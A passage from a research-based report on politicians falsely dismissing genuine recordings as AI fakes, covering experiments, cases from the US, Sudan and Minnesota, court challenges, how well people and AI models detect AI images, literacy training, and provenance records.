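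The researchers' analysis suggests that disbelief in the video explains only a small part of the gap. The deepfake claim raised ratings of how manipulated the clip seemed by 0.94 points, and each extra point on that scale went with a leadership rating about 0.22 points higher. Multiplying the two gives the part of the effect that came from disbelief, which the researchers put at 0.20 of the total 1.22 points, or about a sixth. Given the uncertainty in the 0.20, the share could be between 6% and 30%. For disbelief to explain the whole gap at this rate, the claim would have had to raise the manipulation rating by more than five points on a seven-point scale.

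That estimate is rough, because the researchers could not randomly assign belief. Some people may have decided that the clip was fake because they had formed a good opinion of the politician, which would make disbelief look more important than it was. Measuring belief with a single question is imprecise, which tends to have the opposite effect. The analysis was also exploratory and not preregistered.

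Much of the remaining five-sixths may come from the harm an apology does to the politician. But apologising seemed to do little harm in the October 2021 experiment, where a false claim of misinformation did only 0.10 standard deviations better than an apology. The type of scandal may explain why apologising did more harm in Germany. A transcript of an offensive remark leaves little doubt about what the politician is accused of, so an apology for it mostly shows regret. Slurred speech could come from drink, illness or tiredness, so a politician who apologises for it is in effect admitting to being drunk. The German participants also rated leadership ability, which drunkenness at work damages directly, while the Americans said whether they would support the politician.

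### Other reasons the results differ

Familiarity may have made some of the American clips harder to dismiss as fake. Grohmann and colleagues note that participants in the earlier experiments found half of the videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to judge information as truer when they have encountered it before. The German participants were mostly unfamiliar with both the clips and the politicians. If familiarity explains part of the difference, a false denial should work best in the first hours after a recording appears, before people have seen it repeatedly.

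The Germans also could not vote for either legislator and had no party loyalty to defend, so their reactions may be a poor guide to how a politician's own voters would react. They watched the clips in English, which may have made it harder for them to judge whether the speech sounded natural. They took part more than a year after the last American experiment, when AI tools for making images and audio were widely available. Williamson cites the age of the American data as a reason to be cautious about their reassuring result on video.

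The German study was also small. With 182 participants, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. An effect of one standard deviation is too large to dismiss as noise, but its exact size is uncertain. The study would probably have missed a gain of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations over staying silent.

### Other tests of real video called fake

Three further experiments tested false claims about real video but did not compare them with an apology. The person on screen did not make the claim in any of these experiments.

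In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023), 788 Dutch adults watched a genuine video in which Frans Timmermans promoted the Green Deal, the European Union's plan for cutting emissions. Some then read a fabricated fact-check that either called the video a deepfake or said it contained inaccurate claims. People who read either version found the video less credible than people who saw no fact-check. The effect was still there three days later, and it also appeared when people first read the fact-check after a three-day delay. The fact-check did not change people's support for the Green Deal.

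The effect was modest. In a pretest with 108 people, the video scored 4.37 out of 7 for credibility with no fact-check, 3.84 when the fact-check alleged inaccuracies and 3.78 when it alleged a deepfake. In the main experiment, two groups differed significantly even though they had seen the same material up to that point, so part of the measured effect may reflect differences between the groups.

Participants found the deepfake accusation less credible than the accusation of inaccuracy, yet it lowered their confidence in the video about as much. They could doubt the video without believing it was a deepfake. Confidence fell most among those who thought climate change was urgent, and who therefore probably agreed with Timmermans, so people were not simply using the accusation to reject a message they disliked.

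The Dutch result may have been clearer than most of the American results on video because a fact-check looks independent, while a politician accused of wrongdoing has an obvious motive to lie. An official agency that calls someone else's footage fake might be more credible than the politician but less credible than a fact-check, depending on whether viewers see it as a neutral authority. None of these experiments tested a claim from such an agency.

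Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, mainly studied warnings on actual deepfakes, but they also told some people that a real video was a deepfake. In a 2023 experiment, Americans watched an actor play a local official who admits to taking a bribe, then rated his guilt from −3 to +3, where 3 meant "definitely" guilty. People who saw no warning averaged 2.18. Those who read a general reminder that deepfakes exist averaged 1.49, and those who read that this video had been flagged as a deepfake averaged 1.29, which is still on the guilty side of the scale. The general reminder lowered the rating significantly, but the further drop with the false warning could be due to chance.

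In 2024 the researchers repeated the test in Britain with a different real video, in which an actor played a vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten a burger. The false flag did not significantly affect whether people thought the video was fake or whether they believed the confession. With fewer than 60 people in each false-flag group, neither experiment could rule out a moderate effect. Still, the 2024 result is a reason not to assume that real video becomes easier to discredit every year. The content of a clip may matter more than the date, since it is easier to imagine someone faking a secret recording of a corrupt official than an influencer's dull apology to her followers.

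Persuading people that a video is fake may also not clear the person it accuses. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which British adults watched a deepfake of a witness accusing a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, a warning that the video was probably fake made people much more likely to call it fake and reduced how guilty they thought the politician was. But they still thought him guiltier than people who had never seen the video did. The warning was true, so the result may not apply to false denials of real clips. If it does, a politician who convinced people that a genuine recording was fake would still suffer some of the damage from it, which would fit the weak link between disbelief and leadership ratings in Germany.

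None of these experiments repeats the American video test under current conditions. A repeat would need a real politician, participants who could vote for that politician, a clip the participants had not seen, and a comparison with the politician saying nothing.

### The politician's own record

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a politician's earlier posts of synthetic media change the effect of calling a real clip fake. The experiments on politicians' own denials also took place before 2025, when Trump's account began sharing AI images regularly. Any claim that official AI posts increase or reduce the liar's dividend is therefore an inference.

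The effect could go either way and may depend on the strategy. An official known for AI images could point to their own account as proof that anything can be faked, but the same record gives viewers a reason to distrust the denial. Oppositional rallying depends on loyalty, and supporters who enjoyed the posts have little reason to hold them against the official. Grohmann and colleagues raise the related question of whether repeating denials increases their benefit or eventually turns people against the politician.

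*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, offers a hint that reputation matters. People responding to a politician's false claim that real footage was AI-made cited his bad reputation as a reason to doubt him, though that reputation may have had nothing to do with synthetic media.

An experiment testing whether a politician's history of AI posts changes the benefit of a false denial would be expensive. If a false denial normally raises support by 0.2 standard deviations and a history of AI posts cuts that to 0.1, researchers would need about 12,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly as many as in all five American experiments combined. They would divide participants into four groups, with and without the posts and with and without the denial. They could not use Trump, because almost everyone already knows his record. A little-known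 state legislator would work better, since researchers could show some participants a feed with AI posts and others a feed without them before anyone saw the real clip.

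## What has happened when real footage was disputed?

Politicians have already called genuine recordings fake. One of them is President Donald Trump, who posts fakes himself. On 1 September 2025 a video spread online that showed someone throwing a black bag and then something long and white out of an upstairs window of the White House. Trump told reporters the next day that it was "probably AI-generated". According to *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'* (Bennett, 2025), a White House official had told TIME hours earlier that the video showed a contractor doing "regular maintenance" while Trump was away.

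Trump argued that the windows are sealed and weigh about 600 pounds each. His argument had some support, since Newsday (2025) recalled Michelle Obama saying in 2015 that the windows in the house didn't open. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert then at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed the video. He found none of the watermarks that some AI tools insert, and the shadows and moving flags looked physically right. A good fake could pass the same checks, so they did not prove the video genuine. The official's statement was better evidence, because the White House had no obvious reason to invent a contractor.

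Trump added, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI." He may have been joking, but he was describing the liar's dividend. It is unknown how many people believed him about the window. Reporters could at least compare his claim with his own staff's account. If the press office had waited for him to speak first, reporters would have had little more than a forensic expert's opinion.

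### When the denial is true

A year later the White House rejected pictures that were in fact fake. Images of Trump kissing Natalie Harp, a White House aide, on a golf course appeared online on 14 September 2026. A copy that one X user said he had shared as a joke got more than 10 million views. When Nover and Waldvogel (2026) asked about the images for *REVEALED*, in The Washington Post, the White House replied that this was "clearly a fake photo" and blamed Democrats. Nobody has established who made the photo, so the accusation against Democrats had no support.

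There was evidence independent of the White House that the pictures were fake. In the clearer version, Harp's hand had six fingers, and OpenAI's detector identified the image as made with the company's tools. Neither OpenAI's nor Google's detector flagged a blurry version at first, but the BBC journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh later found a copy that Google's detector did flag. Farid thought someone might have made the blurry version to remove a watermark. Sardarizadeh published his full explanation three days after the images appeared.

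A fake with no extra finger and no surviving watermark would be harder to disprove, because the White House would have to ask people to take its word. Its word is less credible since the president called the window video fake when it was real. Trump's account also posted an altered photograph from Xi Jinping's arrival that same month, and Harp was in that picture too.

This record gives people a reason to doubt the White House even when it is right, though the Harp case does not show that anyone doubted it for this reason. Some people believed the pictures, but there is no sign that they had heard the denial and rejected it because of the record.

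### A leaked recording in Sudan

The Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol faced a more damaging recording than Trump did. In 2023 somebody leaked a conversation in which he and two other men discussed the 2018 revolution and leading political figures in terms likely to embarrass them. On 16 July Ardol posted a joint statement with one of the men, Nour Al-Daem Taha, saying that their opponents had used AI to make the recording from publicly available samples of their voices. Later investigations found the recording was authentic.

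*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* compares reactions to Ardol's statement and to a real deepfake. In March 2024 the Israeli news presenter Jonny Gould posted an AI-made recording in which General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, seemed to order attacks on civilians. The researcher, Eilaf Mohamed, collected about 100 of the most-liked comments under each post on X and sorted them by whether the commenter trusted the post.

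| | Ardol's post | Gould's post |
|---|---|---|
| The recording | Genuine, but he called it AI | AI-made, but he called it genuine |
| Comments analysed | 105 | 106 |
| Trusted the post | 1.9% | 9.4% |
| Distrusted the post | 91.4% | 82.1% |

These figures measure trust in Ardol's post, not in the recording. Most people who distrusted the post thought the recording was real, so the study does not show that Sudanese commenters had little trust in a genuine recording. Only two of the 105 accepted Ardol's claim, and about three more were unsure.

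Some commenters distrusted Gould's post without recognising that the recording was fake. Many objected to him as an outsider or defended the army, and only a tenth of the reasons that Mohamed coded explicitly referred to fabrication. The published percentages imply that about 24 comments accepted the recording, or at least did not question it, and argued that al-Burhan's orders were justified. Together with the ten comments that trusted the post, these suggest that around a third of the commenters took the fake as real or did not question it.

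Ardol's critics gave more technical reasons. Three people were talking over one another, with local slang and private jokes, and the critics argued that AI could not yet produce this. That was a sensible argument in 2023, but it would be weaker against a politician who made Ardol's claim today. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes newer models that generate long scenes with synchronised speech and movement.

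The comparison has other limits. The most-liked comments under a disliked politician's post probably come from his critics, and people who comment differ from those who only read. The two posts also had different authors and audiences, so the gap between 1.9% and 9.4% is weak evidence about whether false denials are generally less convincing than deepfakes.

Another Sudanese case produced far more doubt. Early in the war that began in April 2023, supporters of the army said the rival commander, Hemedti, was dead and that any new footage of him was fake. Some prominent politicians repeated the claim, although detection tools found no sign of AI in the footage. The fact-checking organisation Beam Reports later surveyed people about the rumour. Of 378 respondents who had seen a video of Hemedti after his supposed death, 47.4% thought it was fake or were unsure.

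Wishful thinking probably contributed, since a third of respondents to the same survey said they were happy at the news of Hemedti's death. Ardol seems to have used the rumour too, writing that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, "even those who are deceased". Both cases fit the idea that a denial works best on people who want it to be true. Army supporters wanted Hemedti dead, whereas few commenters on Ardol's post wanted to clear him.

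### Real and fake pictures from Minnesota

In January 2026, people following the news from Minnesota saw both AI-edited pictures that followed the Minneapolis shootings and a photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest that the White House had altered. Mother Jones pointed out that the White House's edit would have been difficult to prove if Kristi Noem had not already posted the original on her official account. Without that post, Levy Armstrong's supporters would have had to persuade people that a realistic government photograph had been altered.

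Fakes also helped cast doubt on a real event. The AI-made pictures of Representative Ilhan Omar with the man who attacked her began to spread less than a day after Trump falsely suggested that she had staged the attack. Some showed her holding a wad of cash. One widely shared version was a photograph of the man with another woman, altered to put Omar in her place. People then cited the pictures as proof that the attack was a hoax. Because the fakes supported a false account of the attack, people could doubt that it was real without claiming that footage of it was AI-generated.

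Asking a chatbot did not reliably settle the matter. Grok, the chatbot built into X, correctly told a user that one picture of Omar looked edited, but then misread the letters "DFF" on her headscarf as "IDF", the Israeli army's initials. "DFF" is the watermark of an account that makes fakes to catch people out. Chatbots can also discredit genuine footage. Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* describes Grok wrongly telling users that a police video of a September 2025 rally was from 2020.

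Weeks after the arrest photograph, the White House posted an AI video in which the American ice hockey player Brady Tkachuk appeared to insult Canadians. Tkachuk had to contradict the White House video at a press conference, truthfully saying that he had never used those words. Renée DiResta expects this kind of confusion to split trust along party lines, with people deciding what is real based on who says so. The reactions in Sudan look similar, but they show only that people followed their loyalties, not that fakes caused this.

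### How often suspected fakes prove real

WITNESS, a human rights organisation, runs a team of forensic experts who examine suspicious recordings for journalists and fact-checkers. In May 2026, it told Meta's Oversight Board that about a third of the cases the team had analysed were authentic media that someone had falsely called AI (WITNESS, 2026).

The one-third figure may not hold for all suspected fakes. According to WITNESS's *Our Work on AI*, the team takes content that people already suspect of being AI-made or manipulated. Journalists are also unlikely to send it anything they can settle themselves. The number of cases may be small, too. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* mentions a report based on "over 40 real-world cases", which may not be the same set. If there were 40 cases and about 13 were real, the underlying share could plausibly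 be anywhere from a fifth to a half.

Some disputes over whether a recording is real are never resolved. In Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?*, Sam Gregory, WITNESS's executive director, describes three disputes over audio. In one, a recording of a politician calling a voter gullible proved to be real. In another, a politician dismissed recordings as AI, but they were also real. In the third, the team could not determine whether a walkie-talkie conversation in which a military leader called for bombing civilians was real. Any count of real and fake items must either assign unresolved cases like this one to a category or exclude them.

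Experts also find it harder to show that something is real than to show that it is fake. A single clear trace of AI can expose a fake, but finding no trace may only mean that the recording is too poor to test. In one case, experts examined an alleged WhatsApp conversation in which Evo Morales, a former president of Bolivia, planned to disrupt an election. They received only a copy made by playing the audio on another device. A Spanish-speaking linguist helped confirm that a recording of Morales was authentic by studying its speech rhythms and grammar, but few disputed clips will get that much attention.

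Wojciak and anlen, both of WITNESS, say that false claims that footage is AI are rising even faster than AI manipulation, but they give no figures. They attribute the growing doubt to realistic video models and poor understanding of the technology. Trump's official AI posts became common during the same period, so a rise in doubt could be due to those posts, the causes Wojciak and anlen name, or both. In Sudan, the doubt evidently began without official AI posts. People there were already calling real recordings AI in 2023, and the official AI video that Mohamed cites as a sign of normalisation, from the Sovereign Council, dates from October 2024.

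Lists of cases are also biased towards denials that failed. If a politician called a genuine recording fake and everyone believed the denial, the recording would be listed as a fake. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the known cases how often false denials succeed, or whether they succeed more often after a leader has spent a year posting AI images. Even if a reliable count showed more false denials, researchers would not know whether people had copied the leader or noticed how good the technology had become.

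### Challenging a recording in court

Dashti uses the term "synthetic doubt" for an objection in court that digital evidence may be AI-made. Such an objection can be useful even if it fails, because it may delay a trial or force the other side to pay for experts. Dashti proposes requiring the party that objects to give a concrete reason to doubt the particular recording, but no chamber of the International Criminal Court has yet ruled on a fully developed synthetic doubt objection.

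The objection could come in written submissions or when the other side presents the recording. Concrete reasons include a missing original file, conflicting versions of the recording, or a detector's alert about a particular face or stretch of audio. Neither a screenshot of a detector's score nor the lack of a provenance record (signed data attached to a file, stating its origin and edits) would be enough by itself. If the reason is good enough, the judges decide how much checking the recording needs. They might order the other side to hand over the original or call an expert, and they could give the recording less weight. They would exclude it only in exceptional cases. If the reason is not good enough, the defence can still argue that the recording proves little.

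Dashti also accepts evidence that the same source has circulated manipulated material. If a government offered footage of a strike from an official account that had also posted AI videos of strikes, the defence could point to those videos and ask for a closer examination. Dashti does not discuss official jokes, which judges might well find irrelevant.

One difficulty is that the court's founding treaty forbids placing any "onus of rebuttal" on the accused. Dashti replies that giving a reason to doubt a recording is different from proving it fake, and compares it with giving notice of an alibi. The defence must give that notice, but the prosecution still has to prove guilt.

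A very good fake makes this harder, because an innocent defendant may know that an event never happened but have no visible flaw to point to. Dashti's proposal would help somewhat, because a lack of supporting evidence for an important recording can count as a reason to question it, and judges should ask less of the defendant when the prosecution holds the original file. But a defendant facing several fabricated items that seem to support one another might still struggle to get any of them examined.

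### What people and AI models can detect

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested how well people and AI models could recognise fake evidence in ordinary civil disputes. They collected 200 real photographs of things like damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts, and had six image generators each make a fake version of every photograph from the same description. 136 adults with no special training each judged ten real and ten fake images, and four general-purpose AI models judged all 1,400. The table leaves out "unsure" answers, which made up 5.4% of people's responses.

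| | Real photographs called fake | All fakes caught | Fakes caught, easiest generator | Fakes caught, hardest generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.8% | 65.4% | 93.0% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 57.8% | 100% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 53.8% | 100% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 32.4% | 95.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 32.2% | 95.4% | 1.5% |

Overall, people called AI-generated images fake about 30 percentage points more often than they did real photographs. The difference was 13 points for Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the generator whose images were hardest to detect. Tan and colleagues describe people's performance on those images as no better than chance, which is slightly too harsh, though a court could not rely on so small a difference.

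People rejected 35.8% of the real photographs, almost exactly the share of real political images that participants rejected in *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*. The match is partly coincidence, since the two studies used different images and questions. But a photograph of a dented car doesn't involve party loyalty, so people evidently reject many real pictures even without a political motive. They did worst on receipts, calling 51.3% of the real ones fake.

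Participants knew that some images might be AI-made. They could not zoom in, question a witness or compare the images with other evidence. Judges and jurors usually have more information, so the error rates do not apply directly to verdicts. The error rates are closer to what might happen when an online shop or an insurer has to settle a claim from a photograph.

The AI models made the opposite mistake, accepting fakes as real. None of them labelled a real photograph fake, so a "fake" label from one of them deserves to be taken seriously. A "real" label is much weaker evidence, because on average the models also gave it to 94% of the fakes from the hardest generator. If a judge thinks a photograph is equally likely to be real or to come from that generator, a "real" label from one of these models should raise the judge's estimate that it is real only from 50% to about 52%.

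The models tested were from late 2025. Newer ones may do better, though image generators have improved too. The models were less accurate when they reported more confidence, whereas people were right 82% of the time when they felt completely certain and much less often when they felt unsure.

Specialised detectors can also wrongly flag real evidence. In Georgia, a detection tool flagged a video presented in court proceedings against protesters because someone had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle around an important detail. Human experts recognised these as ordinary edits. An article in Just Security warns that human rights groups may have to prove in detail that every recording is genuine, while the people they accuse can simply say it is fake. To answer that claim, a group that filmed an abuse on a phone would need the original file, a second recording or a witness; a chatbot's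 assessment that the video was real would not be enough.

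## Does seeing obvious fakes teach people to recognise better ones?

In Tan and colleagues' test, untrained adults often mistook fakes for real photographs and real photographs for fakes. Practice might reduce these errors, and official AI posts offer plenty of it. A picture of the president as pope reaches millions of people, deceives almost none of them and shows how easily anyone can now make such an image. After seeing a few dozen of these pictures, viewers may recognise AI imagery as readily as they recognise advertisements, which could make them harder to fool with a realistic fake.

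Some evidence supports the idea that seeing obvious fakes teaches people to recognise better ones. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) analysed about 287,000 guesses made by 12,500 players of an online game in August 2024. Players seemed to find images from well-known generators such as DALL-E and Midjourney easier to recognise, and the researchers suggest that the public has got used to their style. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested 1,664 people on real and AI-generated faces. Phone users who said they came across AI more often did somewhat better than other phone users, even allowing for age. In *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, Chen, Seo and colleagues found that Americans who had seen deepfakes were nearly seven percentage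 points more accurate than those who had not.

These comparisons could have cause and effect backwards, though. People can report having seen a deepfake only if they recognised it as one, so those who are better at spotting deepfakes will report more exposure even if exposure taught them nothing.

### What a joke can teach

To learn from examples, people need to find out which ones were fake, and the examples need to be about as realistic as the fakes they will meet later. They also need real images for comparison, because someone who studies only fakes may start to mistake real images for fakes.

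Official jokes give viewers little practice at spotting realistic fakes. Viewers know that the Superman picture is fake because it shows something impossible, so they don't need to study the lighting or the hands. That reasoning won't help with a picture of something that could have happened. Official accounts also post more realistic fakes, but they don't say that these are fake. Viewers find out from journalists hours later, as with the Kharg video, or not at all. Trump's account posts plenty of real images too, and AI items were only a small share of its posts even in the busy spring of 2026. But the account doesn't mark which pictures are real, so viewers can't use them to check their guesses.

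Chen and colleagues came closest to testing whether training on obvious fakes helps people recognise better ones. They trained 237 Americans on AI-generated faces with visible flaws, such as odd earrings or blotchy skin. One group studied enlarged examples of the flaws, another saw real faces followed by a fake that shared their features, and a third did both. Before training and after each of two sessions, everyone judged 32 faces. Half were real, a quarter were fakes like the ones in the training, and a quarter were fakes from an older generator, chosen because they had no obvious flaws. The table combines all three groups, and its figures for each kind of fake are calculated from the published averages.

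| | Before training | After one session | After two sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier fakes called fake | 68% | 84% | 83% |
| Harder fakes called fake | 36% | 59% | 57% |
| Real faces called fake | 36% | 41% | 43% |

Before training, people called the harder fakes fake no more often than they did real faces. After one session that showed them only easy fakes, they called the harder ones fake 18 percentage points more often than real faces. This is the best support for the idea that seeing obvious fakes helps people recognise better ones. However, every group received training, so practice on the test may explain some of the gain. The two generators are also versions of the same system, and their faces are far more alike than a cartoon pope and an altered arrest photograph.

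The second session made people slightly worse overall, as they caught no more fakes and rejected more real faces. Most of the change came from the group that had studied only fakes, whose accuracy on real faces fell from 59% to 54%. The groups that had also seen real faces barely changed. The evidence for this difference between the groups is borderline, but the difference matters here because the obvious fakes in an official feed are often the only images viewers can be sure about.

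### How well people do now

In recent studies, people's accuracy at recognising AI-generated images ranged from close to chance to very good, depending largely on the images. Kim and Kim's participants, who took the test between August 2025 and January 2026, got 85% right on portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people judging pictures made with Midjourney v7 were 54% accurate. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most convincing result, as someone trying to deceive people would.

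The subject of an image also matters. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) compared everyday scenes with images of war, disasters, politics and similar subjects. The table also includes *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), which tested portraits, group pictures and other images. The separate rates for Kim and Kim's data come from a reanalysis, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026).

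| Images | AI images called AI | Real images called AI | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 portraits | 84.7% | 14.3% | 70 points |
| Portraits, groups and other images | 76% | 26% | 50 points |
| Everyday scenes | 58.3% | 20.0% | 38 points |
| Online game, 2024 | 63% | About 40% | About 23 points |
| War, disasters, politics and similar | 39.6% | 20.6% | 19 points |
| Hand-picked Midjourney pictures | 51.8% | 44.2% | 8 points |

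People recognised only 40% of the AI images of war, disasters and politics, subjects on which authentic evidence often matters most. Players of the online game also correctly judged fewer than half of the real photographs in which AI had replaced one element. The White House's altered arrest photograph is a similar fake.

Knowing what AI images usually look like can also lead people to mistake real photographs for fakes. The three images that players misjudged most often were all genuine photographs from the US national archives. One showed American troops in Afghanistan, and only 12.6% of players recognised it as real. Roca and colleagues point to its unusual light and colours, and to a helicopter whose rotor blades the camera had frozen. Real photographs are also hard to confirm by eye because few contain anything that proves they are real, whereas a fake may have a visible error such as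 an extra finger.

Kim and Kim's test supports Zach Henry's remark about grandparents more than the polls on approval did. Among phone users, accuracy fell by about 0.6 points for each year of age, or 24 points between the ages of 20 and 60. Among computer users, it fell by about nine points over the same age range.

People also overrate their ability to spot fakes, at least with faces. Chen and colleagues asked participants how sure they were of each answer, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Before training, participants were about 79% sure on average and right 58% of the time. After two sessions, they were 83% sure and right 63% of the time, so most of the overconfidence remained. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues found that the people who made the most errors were the most confident. Kim and Kim found the opposite, perhaps because their portraits were easy enough for people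 to judge how well they were doing.

People who are exceptionally good at recognising faces are only slightly better at spotting AI-generated ones. PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* describes research in which these "super-recognisers" got 57% right.

### Lessons that help, at least briefly

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short lessons. They recruited 1,200 Americans and analysed results from 1,112. One group read tips about common flaws, such as extra fingers and impossible reflections. A second saw the same tips with an example image for each, and a third played a timed game hunting for the flaws. A fourth guessed whether ten images were real or fake and learned the answer each time, and a fifth read a short explanation of how image generators work.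 A control group had no lesson. Everyone then judged five real images and ten fakes, and judged a new set two weeks later.

| Lesson | Fakes called fake | Real images called fake | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 16.0% | 45 points |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 17.0% | 52 points |
| Tips with example images | 74.3% | 20.0% | 54 points |
| Game | 65.7% | 18.6% | 47 points |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 15.7% | 44 points |
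| How generators work | 64.5% | 16.0% | 48 points |

The illustrated tips raised the share of fakes people caught by 13 percentage points, and the written tips raised it by 7.5. The other lessons made no clear difference. Two weeks later, no group did significantly better than the control group. But in a preregistered repeat with 600 people, the illustrated tips still had a clear effect after two weeks, so it is uncertain how long the benefit lasts.

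The lesson on how generators work is the closest to what people learn from officials' joke posts, that AI can make a picture of almost anything. That lesson did not make people measurably better at spotting AI-generated images. Feedback alone did not help either, although ten images may be too few to learn from. People seem to need someone to tell them what to look for, which joke posts don't do.

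Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images. Their main experiment found no clear fall in belief, but it was too imprecise to rule one out. People who had seen the illustrated tips rejected real images four percentage points more often than the control group did, and the true difference could be anything from a one-point improvement to a nine-point loss. In a repeat of the experiment, the difference was close to zero. In an ordinary feed with 59 fakes among 1,000 images, as in the Canadian example, a four-point loss would mean that people rejected 37 more real images while catching only eight more fakes.

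### Why other lessons raised suspicion

*Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* (Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu, 2025) reports a clearer drawback to similar tips. In the experiment, 1,012 Americans saw 20 real headlines with photographs and 20 false ones with AI images, and rated their belief in each headline from 0 to 10. Tips on spotting AI images lowered belief in the false headlines from 4.35 to 3.62, but also lowered belief in the real ones from 4.90 to 4.40. General advice to be sceptical lowered both by about half a point, so it barely helped people tell the real headlines from the false ones.

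Geissler and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Guo's participants judged whether a story was true, so the headline and their own beliefs could add to their doubts, while Geissler's participants judged only images. Chen's participants looked only at faces and had two training sessions, and one group saw no real faces in either session. Geissler's participants had one short lesson and then judged a wide range of scenes.

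This account is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. Geissler's illustrated tips also used only fakes as examples, so a lack of real images may do harm mainly when the training is repeated. But even after a single lesson, people who played the game in the preregistered repeat caught nine points more fakes and also rejected 8.5 points more real images, which left their discernment almost unchanged. Official posts have more in common with the lessons that raised suspicion, because they keep appearing and often carry political claims that viewers already want to accept or reject.

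A longer course can improve discernment without this drawback. The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes DISCERN-AI, a 15-to-20-minute course. It teaches people that well-proportioned, familiar and polished faces are more likely to be AI, that distinctive ones are more likely to be real, and that smooth skin and smiles don't help tell them apart. In tests with over 600 people, participants did worse than chance before the training and better than chance after it, catching more fakes and rejecting fewer real faces. The training still worked 20 days later. But it covers only faces, and it works partly by correcting instincts that seeing a stream of jokes would not correct.

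### Does a poor picture look like a fake?

Someone who has learned to look for visual flaws will find many in genuine video. In 2023 experiments reported in *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) showed Americans a video of an actor explaining how viruses work. One version had a faint, mistimed copy laid over the original, creating a double image, while others had an echo or sound delayed by a second. The researchers asked viewers whether they thought the video was digitally altered. The last row of the table comes from a separate experiment with the same original video.

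| Version | "Yes" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 10% | 43% |
| Ghosting | 63% | 23% |
| Delayed sound | 41% | 37% |
| Echo | 23% | 33% |
| AI-generated face and voice | 54% | 28% |

More people said "yes" to the ghostly recording of a real person than to the deepfake. That answer was correct in a sense, because the researchers had put the recording through a filter and the question did not mention AI. The result therefore shows that people take visual faults as a sign of alteration, but not that they take them as a sign of a deepfake. People also still believed what the actor said. Ghosting lowered the video's average credibility from 6.2 to 5.8 out of 7 in one experiment and made no clear difference in another.

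Phone and security-camera footage has different faults, such as grain, shake, bad light and heavy compression. Wegmann and colleagues tested none of these, so any conclusion about such footage is an inference. Viewers expect a poor picture from a security camera, so it may not make them doubt the recording, whereas a double image in an educational video is surprising. If a poor picture does make them doubt it, witnesses with the cheapest phones will have the most trouble being believed. A clear picture doesn't guarantee belief either, since 43% of viewers were unsure about the untouched video.

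Official posts may teach people the opposite, that gloss is a sign of AI, because many of the portraits are glossy. People who learn this may trust a grainy clip more than they should. Roca and colleagues found that the AI images that fooled players most looked realistic but not professional. A viewer who looks for gloss would accept those images and reject the photograph from Afghanistan. Looking for glitches might also lead a viewer to reject a bystander's video. Wegmann and colleagues advise people to check the source and context as well as the picture, and not to assume that a video without visible flaws is genuine.

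### From designed lessons to unlabelled jokes

None of these experiments used official posts. People probably learn something from the jokes, such as what pictures from popular generators look like and which accounts post them, but there is little reason to expect them to learn much more. The tips that worked told people which flaws to look for, and the researchers tested people straight afterwards. Even then, the gains were modest and may not have lasted. An official account can repeat its examples for years, which might help people remember a lesson, but Chen and colleagues' second session suggests that repetition can make people more suspicious without making them better at recognising fakes.

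What people learn about visual flaws will also go out of date. Guo and colleagues advised people to look for garbled text, but noted that some generators could already render text correctly. Someone who learned what AI images look like from the portraits of 2025 may look for flaws that newer fakes don't have.

Readers learn more about recognising fakes from a news report that prints the altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong beside the original than from any cartoon, because the fake is realistic and they can compare it with the original, knowing which is which. But that lesson comes from the journalists who expose the fake, not the account that posted it.

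## Can labels and provenance records protect real evidence?

Unlike the altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, most disputed images have no known original to compare them with. Technology companies and lawmakers hope provenance records and AI labels can fill this gap. AI labels help expose fakes by marking items that AI made or altered. Showing that a recording is real is harder and requires a provenance record that starts at the moment of filming.

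### How a provenance record works

Most provenance records follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. When a camera that supports the standard takes a photograph, it writes a list of claims about the file, such as the type of device and the time. It also calculates a hash of the image data, a string of characters that changes completely if a single pixel changes. The camera then signs the claims and the hash with a secret key and attaches a certificate identifying the signer.

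If the photographer edits the picture in software that supports C2PA, the software adds a second signed record. This record lists the edits, includes a hash of the new version and refers to the first record. An AI image generator can start a record in the same way, with a claim that AI made the picture.

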